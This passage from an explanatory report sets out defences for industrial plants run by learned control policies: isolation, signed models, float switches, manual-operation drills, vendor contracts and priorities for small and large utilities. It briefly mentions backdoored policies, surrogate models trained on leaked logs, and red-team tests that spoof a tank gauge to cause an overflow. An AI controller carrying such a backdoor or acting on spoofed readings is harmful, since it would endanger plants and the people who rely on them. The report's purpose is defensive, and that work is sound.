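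Segmentation divides a network into zones and lets only approved traffic pass between them. The SANS Institute reports that attackers moved quickly through undivided networks, while similar intrusions into well-structured ones were slower and easier to detect and manage. The institute bases this judgement on incident work and gives no figures.

A one-way gateway goes further because its hardware can only send data out. Engineers can export the tank's records for training, and nobody can send a command back through it. But a policy that runs in the cloud, like Google's cooling controller, cannot work this way because its commands have to return to the plant. A utility that wants this protection needs a policy that runs on its own premises, or one that only gives advice.

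Even a policy that runs on site may depend on outside connections. If the tank controller's clock is set by the office network and the electricity price comes from a website, isolating the plant would leave the policy with stale inputs. The Australian guidance lists time signals, backups and login services among the shared systems that can make isolation fail. Operators should test what the policy does when its price feed stops.

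Some plants can't easily be isolated. The IT Nerd (2026) reports the view of John Strand, who owns a security testing firm, that such advice is good but often doesn't account for equipment that has run for decades and can't be disconnected without serious operational problems. The guidance partly allows for this by accepting strong encryption over shared links for utilities with scattered sites where full physical isolation isn't feasible.

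### Signed models and hard-wired limits

A vendor can sign a policy by computing a fingerprint of the file and encrypting it with a private key. The plant's computer checks the signature before loading the policy, so it will not run a policy whose weights an intruder swapped on a server or during delivery. The signature does not show that the policy is safe, because a vendor can unknowingly sign a backdoored one. An intruder who controls the plant's computer can also disable the check.

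Products that keep learning in service are harder to sign, because their weights change after delivery. One solution is to let a copy learn while a fixed, signed version controls the plant. Staff would test the copy on a simulator, perhaps monthly, and let it replace the signed version only if it passes. They should keep the previous version so that they can return to it quickly. CISA and its partners similarly recommend testing on non-production equipment first and keeping a known good state to restore. The support for these measures comes from expert advice, not field data.

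Hard-wired devices act after everything else has failed. A float switch uses no software, and an overflow pipe needs no electricity. Unlike the programmable safety controllers that Triton attacked, neither can be reprogrammed over a network. But each protects against only one kind of harm. A float switch that guards against overflow won't stop the tank from emptying. It may also stick unnoticed until it is needed, so staff have to test it by lifting the float.

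### Running the plant by hand

In November 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* urged the US government to make infrastructure resilience a central aim of its AI security policy. It cited a result from the SANS survey, which asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep running safely beyond 48 hours without the central control system. Only 15% of respondents said they could fully sustain manual operation for that long. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that another 34% considered themselves partially capable and 40% did not know.

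These are self-assessments, and SANS sells training while several of the survey's sponsors sell monitoring tools, but that doesn't explain why 40% of practitioners did not know the answer. An earlier SANS Institute survey found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual operation. The questions differ, but the results suggest that more organisations have a plan than are sure it would last two days.

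Two days may not be enough. In the 2026 survey, 31% of ransomware incidents shut down a facility or system for eight to 30 days, and 11% did so for one to three months. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) asks operators to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services.

Under manual operation, someone has to visit the tank to switch the pump on and off. The level falls from 4 metres to 2 in five hours with the pump off and takes ten hours to recover with it on, so the pump needs two visits every 15 hours, or about three a day. A utility with ten such tanks would need 32 visits a day. At 45 minutes each, that is 24 hours of work, or three people on eight-hour shifts every day.

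A learned controller can make the handover harder. If its policy saves money by letting the tank run low through the morning, the level might be at 2.4 metres when an attack begins. Staff would then have one hour before it reached the 2-metre limit, instead of the five hours a full tank would give them. The utility could keep more water in reserve by raising the policy's lower limit, but it would lose some of the savings. CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need in a failure.

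Practice appears to help. Most of the Minnesota utilities attacked in July kept running by hand, and Ukrainian crews restored power by hand in 2015. In the SANS survey, 27% of all respondents expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 46% of those that tested their plans every year and included control systems in their continuity planning. The survey is weaker evidence than the incidents because better-funded organisations may both test more and recover faster. Its figures are also expectations, and Hinton cites a finding by the data-backup firm Cohesity that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned.

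Managers may overestimate how ready they are. SANS separately asked senior executives what would happen if attackers fully compromised their office IT, which is an easier scenario than losing the control system. Every executive who answered expected production to continue, though SANS did not disclose how many replied. Plant managers and frontline operators would have to keep production running, but only 58% of the executives' incident exercises required them to attend.

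### What official guidance says about AI

Nine agencies from seven countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, issued the December 2025 principles. They advise operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. They also tell operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it.

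An operator who had to approve every decision of a controller that acts every five minutes would face 288 approvals a day and would soon stop reading them. The agencies suggest a more workable alternative, in which safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the plant's state trigger human intervention. The arrangement at Yokkaichi roughly fits that description.

The agencies recommend setting thresholds in advance for returning the plant to conventional automation or manual control. They want operators to log the AI's inputs and outputs so that investigators can later work out what went wrong. They consider large language models almost certainly unsuitable for making safety decisions. They point to the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and to ETSI's security requirements for AI, but caution that existing AI standards mostly suit office systems.

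CISA's newer CI Fortify programme assumes worse conditions. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that operators should plan for unreliable telecoms, internet and vendors, and for attackers who already have some access to the control network. A learned control policy that depends on its vendor's cloud could be unavailable under these conditions.

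All this guidance is voluntary. In *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects CI Fortify to become a baseline that companies will find hard to ignore after an incident. Binding rules may achieve more. In the SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025), regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but almost 50% fewer financial losses and safety impacts. However, regulated sites may also be larger and richer, so the rules might not explain the whole difference.

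### Contracts, tests and fault reports

An operator has most influence over a supplier before signing the contract. The December 2025 principles recommend asking for:

- a list of the product's software components and the origin of its AI models
- notice when the vendor finds that the AI could give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- limits on how the vendor uses the plant's data
- the ability to run on site without constant internet access
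- control over when to disable AI features

The duty to give notice addresses the problem with TEA1, whose customers were never told that its key had been shortened. The agencies do not cover retraining, so a utility should add it. The vendor could deposit the reward function, simulator and training code with a third party, who would release them if the vendor went out of business.

Lee advises operators to ask AI vendors for continuity commitments in case a market downturn puts the vendors out of business. Operators already depend heavily on automation suppliers. In the 2026 SANS survey, 58% of respondents said they would have to stop operating within a year if their main supplier disappeared tomorrow, and only 10% said they could continue indefinitely. Small utilities have little power to negotiate alone, but several could agree on the same terms and buy together.

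The agencies also recommend regular red-team tests, in which friendly specialists attack the system, but do not specify how much the testers should know. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, the operator should give them the weights, the limits and the network diagrams, so that they spend their time looking for weaknesses instead of reconstructing the design. For the tank, the testers might control one gauge in a simulated plant and try to cause an overflow before any alarm sounds. After the operator fixes the weaknesses they find, the testers should adapt their attack and try again. The tests should run on spare equipment or a simulator, because a mistake on a live plant could cause the harm they are meant to prevent.

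Few operators run full-knowledge tests of a learned policy or anything similar. Only 14% of the executives in the SANS survey reported routine technical testing of their industrial security, and full-knowledge tests would be a small part of that.

A vendor that accepts coordinated disclosure should publish a contact address where outsiders can report faults, and promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. A fault report for a learned policy should describe the whole range of readings that causes the bad action, because a repair that covers only one example may not fix the fault for similar readings. Operators may need an interim measure, such as a tighter pump limit, while the vendor retrains the policy.

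### Where secrecy still fits

The agencies single out network diagrams, asset lists, logic diagrams and safety documentation for protection because these documents stay useful to attackers for years. Measurements become less useful sooner, but a model trained on them may retain some of their information. The vendor's copies of the training data therefore need protection too.

Alarm tolerances and set points are also worth keeping private, but operators can change them after a leak only within limits, because a tolerance can't be tighter than the meters allow. Operating logs need some protection too, since they help an attacker train a surrogate model.

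Staff must still have access to this information in an emergency. The Australian guidance recommends keeping a printed copy of the isolation plan in a secure place, in case an intruder locks everyone out of the computers. Operators can judge whether they rely too much on secrecy by asking what would happen if a particular document leaked. If the leak could lead to an overflow, the plant needs a float switch more than it needs better protection for the document.

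### Priorities for a small water utility

Suppose a town with little money and no security specialist has four operators, three tanks and a learned controller that schedules the pumps. This order puts cheap measures against known attacks first.

1. **Take every PLC off the internet.** List each modem and supplier connection, and disconnect any that nobody needs. Put the rest behind one gateway with strong login checks. This blocks the kind of attack that hit other small utilities in 2026.
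2. **Practise running by hand.** Three tanks need about ten visits a day. Start with one shift, then try a weekend, and write down what went wrong. Make sure more than one person knows how, since 68% of respondents to the SANS survey said losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.
3. **Fit and test float switches.** One should stop the pump when a tank is nearly full, and another should sound an alarm when it is low.
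4. **Keep offline copies.** Store the PLC programs, the policy and the paper instructions where an intruder can't delete them.
5. **Add a second level measurement.** Until there is money for pressure gauges, compare the screen with the painted scale on every visit.
6. **Improve the supplier contract at renewal.** Ask first for an off switch and for notice of known faults.

If the town can't afford the first three steps, it should postpone the learned controller. Watermarks, encrypted control and secret weights can wait, because none of them would keep water flowing after someone hijacked a PLC.

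### Priorities for a large grid operator

A transmission operator has specialists and money, but it also faces determined attackers and runs equipment that nobody could operate entirely by hand. Its fallback is conventional automation, with crews ready to switch substations manually.

1. **Build and test complete isolation.** The Australian guidance gives a fictitious transmission company five steps: block remote workers, block remote access from the company's own premises, cut links with office systems, cut less important links with other grids, and finally isolate the vital systems completely. The operator should test all vital systems together, because a partial test can miss dependencies. If a learned tool gets weather forecasts through the office network, it will lose them at the third step.
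2. **Secure enough measurements.** Choose them so that no false set of readings can pass the bad-data test, and authenticate them over every shared link.
3. **Limit what learned tools can do.** Put independent checks on their commands, and rehearse the switch to conventional automation while the grid is under stress.
4. **Monitor the control network.** Lee reports that organisations with full visibility of their industrial networks contained ransomware in five days on average, against 42 across the industry. His firm sells such monitoring, and organisations that can afford it probably have other advantages too.
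5. **Test with full knowledge every year.** Use a replica of the control system, and include attackers who have trained against the latest policy.
6. **Control models and suppliers.** Accept only signed policies, try each one in an advisory role first, and have a plan for replacing the vendor. In the SANS survey, 42% of respondents said that changing their main automation vendor would take one to three years, so the plan has to cover years without support.
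7. **Protect the sensitive details.** Restrict access to precise line data, alarm settings and training simulators.

The grid operator can work on several of these measures at once, but it should fund isolation and secure measurements before spending heavily on secrecy, because they protect the grid even if an attacker has already copied the files.
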